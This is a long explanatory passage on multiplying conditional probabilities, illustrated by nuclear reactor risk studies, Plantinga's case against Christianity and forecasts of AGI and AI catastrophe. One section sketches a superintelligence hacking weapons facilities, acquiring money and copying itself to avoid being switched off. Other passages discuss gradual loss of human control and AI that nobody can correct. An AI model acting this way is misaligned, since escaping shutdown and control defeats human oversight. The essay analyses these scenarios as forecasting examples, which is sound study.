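Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each path to a meltdown is a list of conditions: the pipe breaks, the emergency cooling fails, and so on. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken valves, failed pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to find the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

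Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the whole sequence happens once in ten million years. But the pumps may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design flaw. When several components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of having spare components.

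The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of documentation for reliability software, the model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, and it leaves out the chance that several fail independently. If beta is 10%, the two pumps in the example fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The core then loses its cooling once in a million years, ten times as often as if the pumps failed independently.

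A third pump makes the difference much larger. If failures were independent, it would reduce the frequency to once in a billion years. Under the beta-factor model, the frequency stays at once in a million years, because whatever disables two pumps also disables the third. Assuming independence now understates the frequency by a factor of a thousand. An analyst of a redundant system can list many failures that must all happen, and each addition makes the result look more reassuring, even if the same event could cause all of them.

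### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The alternative to breaking the risk down was to ask experts to estimate it directly. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 about an accident that might kill 3,400 people. Based on their answers, the Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

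In the early 1970s the commission paid for a far more detailed study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about 60 people three years. They traced thousands of possible accidents through event trees and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year among 100 reactors. They thought these probabilities might be off by a factor of five in either direction. They put the probability of the largest accident they considered, with 3,300 deaths, at about one in a billion per reactor per year. That is a thousand times lower than the experts' figure for an accident of similar size, though the two groups made different assumptions about the plants and about evacuation.

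Critics attacked the calculations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group of outsiders led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. Their clearest example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which must slide into the core to shut the reactor down. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods are independent, all three fail together one time in a trillion. If instead the failure of one rod means a 1% chance that all three fail, all three fail together one time in a million. This second assumption amounts to a beta factor of 1%.

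The study's team did not know which of these was closer to the truth, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". A simple average would have given roughly one in a million, a thousand times higher. As in the model of the strong and weak candidates, someone who is unsure which description is right should average the two probabilities, weighting each by how likely its description is. For that weighted average to be as low as one in a billion, the team would have needed to be 99.9% sure that the rods were independent.

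Evidence on the whole shutdown system suggested a smaller error. The commission's staff had found one case of an inoperable system in 659 years of reactor operation. From this they calculated a failure probability four to five times the study's estimate. One case is weak evidence, but it shows that a very bad calculation for one part of a system need not make the total wrong by the same factor.

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's overall figure was too high or too low, and were certain only that it was less precise than the study claimed. Neglecting common causes made the risk look smaller, but making cautious assumptions elsewhere and giving operators little credit for improvising made it look larger. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shown that both common causes and improvisation matter. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed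 to be independent, including, after five and a half hours, the last of eleven relief valves. By then the operators were adding water with a pump not designed for the purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

The review group thought the method was sound and wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show that the risk of a core melt was far below what experience alone could establish. In response to the group's review, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

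Two months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the study's figure was right, the chance of a core melt in the 659 reactor-years counted by the commission's staff was about 3%. A rate ten times higher would have made it 28%. The accident was therefore evidence against the estimate, but like Trump's nomination it was a single event and could not show which part of the calculation was wrong.

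The accident at Three Mile Island also supported some of the study's findings. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short Nuclear Regulatory Commission history by Thomas Wellock, explains that the team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and that both occurred in the accident. Only months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect these findings. A breakdown can evidently rank dangers usefully even when its total is unreliable. But the ranking can contain the same error, because ignoring common causes makes accidents that require several failures look too rare. The study did not identify fire as an important danger, but the reviewers were not convinced that its contribution was negligible.

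The electricity industry took a more favourable view of the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which sets the Lewis report against earlier reviews by the industry's research institute, concluded that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the estimate with the operating record, including that of naval reactors, and concluded that the estimate could not be too low. But Lewis and colleagues had counted only about 300 years of operation for the largest commercial reactors and 2,000 for naval ones, whose relevance they questioned. Even if the true rate had been ten times the study's, there would have been about a one in three chance of no core melt in all that time.

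Lewis and colleagues also asked for analysis of precursors, incidents in which part of an accident sequence has already happened. Later precursor studies took such incidents from plant records and estimated how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. This avoids some of the trouble with imagined events, since a fire that disables five systems at once is included in the calculation even if nobody foresaw it. But analysts still have to estimate the part that did not happen. The Reactor Safety Study's team had tried this for Browns Ferry and put the chance of a core melt, once the fire had started, at one in 300. They treated the time at which the last four relief valves failed as random, but the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out.

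### Making the common factor a condition

Once someone has identified a common factor, the remedy is to give it a place of its own in the breakdown. In the election model, the forecaster first asks whether the candidate is strong and then estimates the six stages separately for each answer. He multiplies along each branch and adds the results:

| Branch | Probability of the branch | Six stages | Product |
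|---|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate | 0.2 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 | 0.106 |
| Weak candidate | 0.8 | 0.4⁶ = 0.004 | 0.003 |

The forecaster now only has to imagine a strong candidate and judge how such a candidate would do at each stage, instead of imagining how four victories would change his mind about a fifth. A result by Ellis and Spiegler suggests why this is easier. They prove that a person who considers causes before their effects, and follows every direct link between them, reaches the correct joint probability without longer chains of inference. But the proof does not cover people who must also reason back from an observation to a hidden cause. The forecaster still has to do this when he decides, from the polls and the candidate's record, that the candidate has a 20% chance of being strong.

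The six-stage forecast now depends mostly on that figure, which is a single judgement about the candidate. If the forecaster changes it to 10%, the chance of winning falls from 11% to 6%, and if he changes it to 30%, the chance rises to 16%. Raising a weak candidate's chance at each stage from 40% to 50% would add only about one percentage point. The forecaster may have no better basis for this judgement than for a direct estimate of the outcome, but he does know to spend his time on it.

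Separating cases by one common factor may not be enough. Two equally strong candidates may differ in money or in the quality of their rivals, and the stages will then still be related within each branch. Conditions can also become related during the race, as when an early win creates momentum. The forecaster has to include that momentum in the later probabilities even after separating strong candidates from weak ones.

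The hardest factors to include are those nobody has thought of. In two experiments, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (*Reverse Bayesianism*, 2022) found that people did not expect outcomes they had neither observed nor heard about. A forecaster who asks what could connect his conditions will probably think of familiar answers. An engineer listing common causes of pump failure in 1974 might have included a shared power supply but forgotten fire.

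He can still allow for an unknown factor without naming it, as the beta-factor model does. In an election forecast, he would set aside some probability that the candidate has an advantage the forecaster doesn't understand, which would give the candidate a 90% chance of passing each stage. If he sets aside 5%, this alone adds 0.05 × 0.53, or 2.7%, to the chance of winning. To estimate 1.6%, he would therefore have to be more than 97% sure that no such advantage exists. Engineers can estimate their allowance from records of pumps and valves that failed together. A forecaster has no such records for something that has never happened, so he has to choose the 5% by judgement.

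## The second error: listing conditions that are not strictly necessary

A forecaster can get every conditional probability right and still underestimate an outcome, because it may happen even though a listed condition fails. The product covers only the cases in which all the conditions hold. The forecaster has to add the other cases:

P(outcome) = P(outcome and all conditions hold) + P(outcome and some condition fails)

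The last term is the residual probability. It was 0.02 in the example of the advanced course with unlimited places, because four students passed and applied without having studied well.

### When the residual probability matters

The residual probability is the chance that some condition fails, multiplied by the chance that the outcome then happens anyway. For example, an outcome might be certain if all the conditions hold and have a 5% chance if any of them fails.

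| Product of the conditions | Chance that some condition fails | Residual probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% | 81% |
| 30% | 70% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 4.95% | about 6% |

Leaving out the residual probability barely changes the estimate in the first row but makes it six times too low in the last. Alternative routes therefore matter most when a breakdown gives a very small number, which is also when people are most likely to find the number reassuring.

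When a list of conditions is long, it is common for exactly one to fail. If ten independent conditions each have a probability of 80%, the chance that all ten hold is 11%, while the chance that exactly one fails is 27%. If the outcome still occurs in a quarter of the cases where exactly one condition fails, those cases alone add almost seven percentage points to its probability.

It is therefore worth checking that each condition is strictly necessary before multiplying.

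### Supposing a condition false

One way to check whether a condition is necessary is to suppose it is false and look for a plausible way the outcome could still happen. If there is one, the condition is not necessary. Good batteries are not necessary for the Walkman to work, because the listener can plug it into the wall.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, do much the same with an argument from the popular press. Before a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every intellectual field) could wipe out humanity, people would supposedly have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at any of these points.

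Most of these conditions are not strictly necessary. If nobody gives the AI access to weapons, it might hack into the facilities that hold them. If nobody gives it resources, it might make money on the financial markets. If people try to switch it off, it may already have copied itself elsewhere. Only the first condition is strictly necessary, since a superintelligence that nobody builds cannot harm anyone.

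These stories show that the outcome is possible without the conditions, but not how probable it is. Someone who thinks such a break-in has one chance in a thousand can keep the condition and add a small probability that the outcome happens without it. The stories also depend on the definition of superintelligence, because a less capable AI might need people to give it access.

A forecaster who finds a plausible way for the outcome to happen without one of the conditions can estimate the probability of that route separately and add it to the product. Or he can widen the condition, for example from "people give the AI access to weapons" to "the AI gets access to weapons", and raise its probability to match. If he does neither, he should present the product as a lower bound, as Joe Carlsmith does with his estimate for AI takeover.

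Widening a condition too far makes it useless for estimating a risk. Swoboda and colleagues discuss another argument that attributes the dangers of AI to human frailty. Its defenders can answer every counterexample by finding some human weakness behind it, but this makes the claim trivially true. Similarly, "something goes wrong" is a necessary condition for any disaster, but nobody can estimate its probability without first estimating the probability of the disaster.

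### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion were arguing about omitted routes long before Yudkowsky's post. In *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga (2000) asked how strongly historical evidence, without faith, could support the central claims of Christianity. He understood those claims to be that people need salvation, that Jesus was God incarnate, that his death atoned for human sin, and that salvation is open to everyone. Plantinga is a Christian, and he based his version of the historical case on the work of Richard Swinburne, another Christian philosopher.

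| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 90% |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 90–100% |
| Jesus' teachings can sensibly be extended to the central claims | 70–90% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 60–80% |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 90% |
| The extension of his teachings to the central claims is true | 70–90% |

The lowest figures multiply to 21%, and the midpoints to about 35%. Plantinga thought his estimates were generous. He called the effect the "principle of dwindling probabilities" and concluded that someone with only this evidence should be agnostic. In his view, people who know that Christianity is true must know it through the work of the Holy Spirit instead.

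Plantinga made every probability conditional on the earlier ones, so he avoided the error of treating the conditions as unrelated. He also knew that an outcome can happen without one of the listed conditions. To explain the method, he imagined a party that Paul has a 90% chance of attending, and that Eleonore has a 90% chance of attending if Paul does. The chance that both attend is 81%, and Eleonore's own chance is at least that high because she might come without Paul. A footnote gives the full formula. For example, if she has a 50% chance of coming when Paul doesn't, her overall chance is 86%.

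But Plantinga never estimated this extra term for Christianity. He showed only that the probability was at least 35%, so it could still be 90%. To show that the evidence was too weak, he needed an upper bound.

Checking which conditions are necessary helps to find an upper bound. The central claims could be true even if God had never revealed them. They could also be true if God had raised Jesus for some reason other than to endorse his teachings, such as to reward a holy life, as Plantinga himself notes. So neither the revelation nor the endorsement is necessary. God's existence is, and so is the resurrection if it counts as one of the central claims, as Swinburne thinks it does. Suppose that the resurrection has a probability of 70% given only that God exists. The upper bound is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so figures close to Plantinga's own would put the answer between 35% and 63%.

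In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, taken from a 2004 paper, Swinburne complained that Plantinga had acknowledged the other routes and then ignored them. He described one in which Jesus' teachings do not extend to the central claims and God did not endorse those teachings, but did endorse the teaching of the church Jesus founded. Swinburne admitted that this might not be very probable. With Plantinga's other midpoints unchanged, it would add about one percentage point to Plantinga's estimate. A route in which God also endorsed Jesus' teachings, but they still do not extend to the central claims, would add about nine.

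He also objected that the argument would count against any long piece of reasoning in history or science. A page about Julius Caesar makes many claims, and the probability that all of them are true is lower than the probability that the first one is, but it may still be high. Swinburne's neatest example involves 100 widgets. Someone inspects 90 of them at random and finds that all 90 are red. Swinburne thinks 90% is a reasonable probability that the other ten are red too, which means that each of these ten conditions must have a probability of about 99%, given the earlier ones. Laplace's rule of succession agrees with him:

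91/92 × 92/93 × ... × 100/101 = 91/101 = 0.90

The product stays high because each red widget is further evidence that the rest are red. To know whether the conditions in the case for Christianity support one another this strongly, we have to examine the conditions themselves, not just count them.

### Adding evidence along the way

The other main objection concerns when the evidence is considered. Given the same evidence, a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies, so the resurrection, understood as an act of God, cannot be more probable than God's existence. But the resurrection can be more probable after someone has considered the historical evidence than God's existence was before.

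Suppose that, on general grounds, there is a 50% chance that God exists and a 20% chance that God became incarnate in Jesus. Swinburne has suggested that the evidence about Jesus' life and resurrection had a probability of about 0.1 if God became incarnate and 0.001 if not. This hundredfold difference raises the odds of the incarnation from 1:4 to 25:1, or a probability of about 96%. Because the incarnation implies that God exists, God's existence must now be at least 96% probable too, so the original 50% does not limit the final probability of the incarnation.

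Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) began a long exchange on this subject. He and Lydia McGrew, who summarises their objection in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), argued that Plantinga had confused a prior probability (before considering the specific evidence) with a posterior probability (after considering it). Plantinga could defend the arithmetic by including all the historical evidence in the background knowledge from the start, but then his first figure, for God's existence, would also have to reflect the evidence for the resurrection.

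The same mistake is possible in any breakdown. A forecaster who takes the first probability from last year's report and the later ones from this year's news misapplies the chain rule, which requires all the probabilities to be based on the same body of evidence.

Thomas Crisp tried to defend the upper limit in 2009. He accepted that a prior probability does not generally limit a posterior one, but thought it nearly did here. He argued that nobody can say how likely the evidence about Jesus would be if a god existed, so it is hard to see how that evidence could make a god's existence much more probable. Even if the evidence were twice as likely with a god as without one, a prior of 50% would rise only to 67%, and the resurrection could not be more probable than that.

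Lydia McGrew answered with an example. A stranger who appears to live in Croatia emails her about philosophy. If she had never heard of Croatia, she would have no idea how likely such an email was, given only that some Croatian existed. By Crisp's reasoning, the email could then hardly be evidence that Croatians exist, which is absurd. She doesn't need to know that probability to treat the email as evidence, as long as the email would be far less likely if there were no Croatians.

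She is right about the logic, but the comparison favours her. Few people would doubt where an ordinary email came from, whereas sceptics attribute the reports of the resurrection to fraud, hallucination or storytelling. She thinks the evidence would be extraordinarily improbable without a supernatural cause, and readers who disagree will get a much lower answer. They disagree with her about the historical evidence, which a principle about long lists can't settle.

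Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, a reply to Swinburne's review of the book, still maintained that such arguments do not even show Christian belief to be more probable than not. This is true of his product, since "at least 35%" does not establish "more than 50%", but the product does not estimate how probable the belief is on all the evidence.

He added that little in his project depended on the number. A suspect may know that he is innocent because he remembers spending the afternoon on a solitary hike, even though the evidence available to everyone else points to his guilt. A high probability would also not be enough for knowledge. Someone who hears that there is a 90% chance of rain should believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. Plantinga replied to Timothy McGrew at length in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and the McGrews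 answered in the same issue with *On the historical argument* (2006). In 2018, Lydia McGrew still regarded the principle as refuted.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI

A more recent breakdown concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy held an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was by 2043. It defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

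Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in forecasting competitions. They used the term "transformative AGI" because they thought the contest had set a much higher bar than human-level intelligence. They took the outcome to require AI already in large-scale use by 2043, costing no more than $25 an hour.

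| Condition, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
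| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The lowest number is based on the cost of computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AI performing as much computation as a human brain would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 40,000. They expected better hardware to contribute a factor of 100 at most, so the rest would have to come from AI that needed far less computation than a brain, which they thought possible but unlikely.

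They knew that multiplying ten probabilities was "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether they had overlooked parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities. They believed they had done neither. They had worded the conditions generally, without assuming any particular algorithm, and their one firm technical assumption was that the AI would run on transistors made in expensive factories.

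They had also adjusted their probabilities for a world on its way to transformative AGI. They expected companies in such a world to build chip factories and power stations much faster than usual, which raised the probability of success. They also expected governments to be more alarmed and rival countries to be more likely to attack, which lowered it. This was an improvement on Silver's forecast, because he had not explained how success at one stage should affect the others.

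They also did not underestimate the danger of missing a route. They compared new technology to a foggy forest, which can be crossed if even one path is open, however many others are blocked. Their example was a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that dismissed space flight because a rocket has nothing to push against in a vacuum. But a rocket moves by expelling its own propellant, so it doesn't need anything outside to push against.

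### Which of the ten conditions are necessary

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described their conditions as necessary and together sufficient, in which case the product equals the probability of the outcome. To justify their title, they need to be very sure that the conditions are necessary. By their own numbers, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one condition fails. If transformative AGI had even a 1% chance of happening in that case, the total would be about 1.4% and the title would be wrong.

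Some conditions are necessary because of how the outcome is defined. AI that costs $1,000 an hour is not transformative AGI under that definition, however clever it is. Robots are also necessary if "nearly all valuable tasks" includes plumbing and nursing. But the contest's organisers wrote that their real interest was the threat to human existence, and they welcomed essays about related concepts. It is easy to imagine such a threat without robots, with AI doing the intellectual work and people doing the rest.

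Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised that cost and versatility would be irrelevant to some dangers, such as an AI that designs a single deadly virus. They assumed the judges were worried about AI doing ordinary work on a huge scale. Anyone who quotes their 0.4% as the chance of dangerous AI by 2043 is therefore applying it to a different outcome, for which several of the conditions are not necessary.

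Whether the condition about chips is necessary also depends on the definition. The contest asked about AI that people *can* train to do nearly all tasks, which might mean only that the technology exists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to mean that companies must already be using it everywhere. If the technology only has to exist, a huge expansion of chip production is unnecessary.

The condition about learning is the hardest to judge. People take 20 to 30 years to learn complex jobs, mostly by practising one thing after another, and an AI that needed as long would miss the deadline. But an AI that learned no more per hour than a person could practise day and night and get through ten years of 40-hour weeks in under two and a half years, at least in work that did not require waiting for other people or for slow experiments. The condition is easier to meet than it sounds if that counts as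 learning faster than humans, and isn't necessary if it doesn't.

The conditional probabilities are also doubtful. AI that costs less than $25 an hour probably needs much less computation than a brain, and so fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that manufacturing would be easy if few chips were needed, and that their 46% was well above their unconditional figure, but 46% may still be too low.

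The order of the list causes another problem. The condition about war comes after the one about chips, so its probability should assume that chip production has already grown massively. That rules out most wars that would have stopped the growth, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The 70% probability of avoiding derailment by war is therefore too low, unless the 46% for chips was estimated assuming peace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged in a footnote that a different order might make more sense here, but thought it would make more difference to their estimates for 2100.

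They treated depressions more carefully. They put the chance of a severe depression at about 10% and the chance that it would delay AGI past 2043 at 50%, which gave a 5% chance of derailment. The condition rules out only depressions that delay AGI past 2043, so it still holds if AGI arrives by then despite a depression.

The objections differ greatly in how much they could change the result.

| Change to the forecast | Result |
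|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Remove all five conditions about derailment | 1.1% |
| Remove faster learning, robots and chip production | 3.6% |
| Remove all eight of these | 9.6% |
| Keep all ten, but treat algorithms, learning and cost as certain | 10.4% |

Removing eight of the ten conditions makes the estimate 24 times as high, but that only just reaches the bottom of the judges' range. The other two, algorithms and cost, are necessary on almost any definition, so a critic who wants an estimate well above 10% has to dispute the probabilities assigned to them.

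One online critic argued instead that the longer the list, the more likely a forecaster is to underestimate one of the probabilities. The chance of not underestimating might be 90% for the first condition, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%, because it gets harder to imagine that all the earlier conditions have been met. Multiplied together, these give only an 8% chance that the model is correct. But this calculation itself includes an unnecessary condition, that no probability is underestimated. A forecaster can underestimate one number, overestimate another and still get the total right.

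The list may also be too short. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described how AI had failed to replace radiologists, partly because hospitals guard their data and each hospital works differently. Yet they included no condition about whether employers would adopt the technology. If adoption can fail while all ten conditions hold, the conditions are not sufficient, which would make their estimate of 0.4% too high.

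### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast can't be scored yet because its deadline is sixteen years away, but there is already evidence about several of its conditions. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that something fundamental was missing from the algorithms. One of their examples was self-driving cars, which had not affected taxi drivers' jobs after 16 years of heavy investment. Waymo has since expanded its driverless taxi service to several American cities. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them, so this is only modest evidence that their 60% for algorithms was too low.

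AI has also become much better at writing software and at mathematics, and the price of using a model of any given ability has fallen steeply. Both trends make the conditions about algorithms and cost more likely to be met, although the forecast requires AI that can do nearly all work for under $25 an hour.

Investment in chips and power has also grown quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected rapid construction in a world on its way to transformative AGI, so this growth counts in favour of the condition without contradicting them, but it is not evidence about robots.

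If a reader now treats algorithms, learning and cost as certain and changes nothing else, the estimate is about 10%. But AI that capable would probably also help engineers design robots and build factories. Raising the probability for robots to 90% and for chips to 80% gives 27%, well inside the judges' original range. These inputs are deliberately favourable, since nobody has yet built AI that can learn nearly every job. The calculation also keeps the 38% chance of avoiding every derailment, and little has happened since 2023 to test that figure.

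### A formula that includes the other routes

An analyst can guard against forgotten routes by giving them a term in the formula from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, did this in October in a study of how AI might cause human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They call any of these an existential outcome. The obvious breakdown has two conditions: AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and humanity fails to survive or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term:

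P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

The added term covers, among other things, a gradual loss of control. People might hand over one decision after another to AI and lose the skills and institutions they would need to take those decisions back, without ever experiencing a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who omits the term assumes it is zero.

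They also object to multiplying general properties of an AI, such as its autonomy, its access to the outside world and its ability to keep running. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so multiplying them assumes that each property is necessary. But an AI without direct access to other systems can still do harm through people who act on its advice, and a single action can have lasting effects after the AI has stopped running.

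Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, so I use invented ones to illustrate the effect of the extra term. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 10% and leads to an existential outcome one time in five. The first term is then 2%. If people also gradually lose control in 3% of the cases without a catastrophe, this adds 0.9 × 0.03, or 2.7%, for a total of 4.7%. A new safety measure that halved the chance of a catastrophe would reduce the total only to about 3.9%, because people could still gradually lose control in the futures where the measure had prevented a catastrophe. An analyst who had left out the second term would expect the risk to halve.

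## The third error: moderate probabilities and long lists

An analyst can make every probability conditional on the earlier ones, add a term for the alternative routes, and still get an answer that is far too low if the probabilities are too close to 50%. One probability that is slightly too low has little effect on the answer, but a long list may contain twenty of them, and multiplying them compounds the error.

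### How the length of a list sets the answer

People who are unsure about a condition often give it something like 50%. If they do this for n conditions, the product is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three conditions, 1 in 64 for six, about 1 in 1,000 for ten and about 1 in 17 million for 24. The product depends only on the number of conditions, whatever the subject. With a long list, a forecaster who professed ignorance about each condition ends up almost certain that the outcome won't happen. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that this effect produced much of Joe Carlsmith's low estimate for AI takeover.

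The table shows how probable each condition must be for the product to reach a given level, if all the conditions are equally probable.

| Conditions | For a product of 10% | For a product of 50% | For a product of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 79% | 96.5% |
| 6 | 68% | 89% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% | 99.0% |
| 24 | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose ten conditions gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance, wrote that getting above 10% would take "probabilities that feel unreasonably high". Their estimate is equivalent to ten probabilities of about 58%, and reaching 10% would take ten of about 79%. A probability of 79% is not unreasonable in itself. They had specific reasons for some of their low numbers, above all the 16% for running costs, and those reasons should be answered. But the feeling that the higher numbers are unreasonable is weak evidence against them, because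 a list of ten conditions that were in fact likely would produce the same feeling.

Errors in a long list of probabilities distort the product much less when they are random than when they all lean the same way. If each of sixteen probabilities is wrong by a factor of 1.1, with some too high and others too low at random, the errors mostly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If all sixteen are too low by that factor, the product is too low by a factor of 4.6.

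Forecasters tend to underestimate the probability of nearly certain conditions, even when they have no wish to make the outcome look unlikely. If a condition's true probability is 99%, a forecaster can overestimate it by at most one percentage point but can easily underestimate it by ten. A finely divided list consists mostly of nearly certain conditions.

### A 90% claim in 24 parts

A dialogue on LessWrong gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, split into 24 parts that must all be true. Someone who treats the parts as independent and gives each one 95% will get 0.95²⁴, or 29%, for the whole claim. To get 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%.

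Simplicia, the character who presents the example, goes a little too far when she says that the need for such extreme numbers should be a clue that the parts are not really independent, and that the division was a poor one for getting the right answer. The extreme numbers are a clue only when it is hard to believe that each part is so reliable for its own reasons. A machine with 24 unrelated components, each of which works 99.6% of the time, works 90% of the time, and an engineer who multiplied the 24 numbers would be correct. If the components worked only 95% of the time, the machine would fail more often than not.

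When the parts are related, their correct probabilities are usually uneven. One reader of the dialogue imagined a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. The first bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and if it is, the other 99 are certain to be blue too. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is therefore 1/3, not 1/3 to the 100th power. The 24 parts might follow a milder version of this pattern, with 92% for the first and 99.9% for each of the others, which also gives a product of 90%.

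When a common factor links the conditions like this, the later conditional probabilities should often be extreme. As a test, Soares adds that they should be so high that splitting the claim further could not lower the product much. This test suits related conditions. If a new condition is unrelated to the others, its probability should stay the same however many of them have held. A reader in a later discussion gave the example of both winning the lottery and being struck by lightning, which remains unlikely however one thinks about it.

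### Extreme numbers and the fear of overconfidence

Many people who use breakdowns have learned to distrust numbers like 99.6%. They have read that things people call 90% certain usually happen less than 90% of the time. Yudkowsky thought these readers were the most vulnerable to the error.

Good calibration does not require moderate numbers. Suppose a forecaster finds that when she feels 99% sure of an answer in a general-knowledge quiz, she is right only 95% of the time. She should then write 95% in quizzes. But if she writes 95% for each of the 24 parts, and whole claims of this sort turn out to be true 90% of the time, each part is holding about 99.6% of the time, so her caution has made her estimates too low for both the parts and the whole. She learned from the quiz how often she is right about quiz questions, which may be a poor guide to how often the next item on a list holds when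 all the earlier ones have.

Extreme probabilities are common in ordinary life, but they are harder to defend on disputed subjects. In an exchange under a later essay about AI risk, one reader said that 99% is not very high and that he was much surer of many things. Another agreed, but asked how many of those beliefs several well-informed people thought were probably false. He couldn't think of one. A forecaster can apply this question to each condition. 99% may be too low if everyone who accepts the earlier conditions would also accept the next one, but it needs a strong argument if informed people who accept the earlier ones still disagree about it.

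The example of the 24 parts also assumes that the correct answer is known, which it isn't for a real forecaster. Someone who gives each part 95% and the whole 90% has contradicted herself, but the contradiction doesn't show which number to change. Yudkowsky's complaint assumes that her estimates for the parts are too low. Her direct estimate of the whole could equally be too high, because she hadn't noticed how much the outcome required. Experiments in which researchers divide the same question in different ways provide evidence about which error is more common, but in a particular case she has to consider whether any of the parts is likely to fail.

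### Long lists in arguments for catastrophe

Simplicia brought up the 24 parts in response to an argument for near-certain disaster. Her pessimistic opponent, Doomimir, divides the future into two periods. In the first, AI systems are weaker than people, who can correct them when they misbehave. In the second, the systems are stronger and nobody can correct them. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change between the periods. He argues that even if engineers foresee three quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first real attempt, and nobody will have prepared for the remaining six.

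Yudkowsky had made the charge against people who think an outcome such as Trump's nomination is unlikely, and Simplicia makes it against people who think humanity's survival is unlikely. If survival requires 24 things to go right, giving each a moderate probability will make survival look hopeless, just as it would for any other outcome. She asks whether there is a version of the argument that does not need 24 independent hazards, each with a 99.6% chance of going well. Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

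She compares this with AI image generators. A sceptic could once have listed everything an image generator would have to learn, including what hands and birds look like and which colours go well together, and concluded that nobody would manage all of it at once. But the problems were related, and image generators exist. A reader replied that nobody did manage it all at once. The first generators were terrible, and engineers improved them step by step, which they could do because a bad picture harms no one. Doomimir's argument concerns a case where the first serious failure is fatal.

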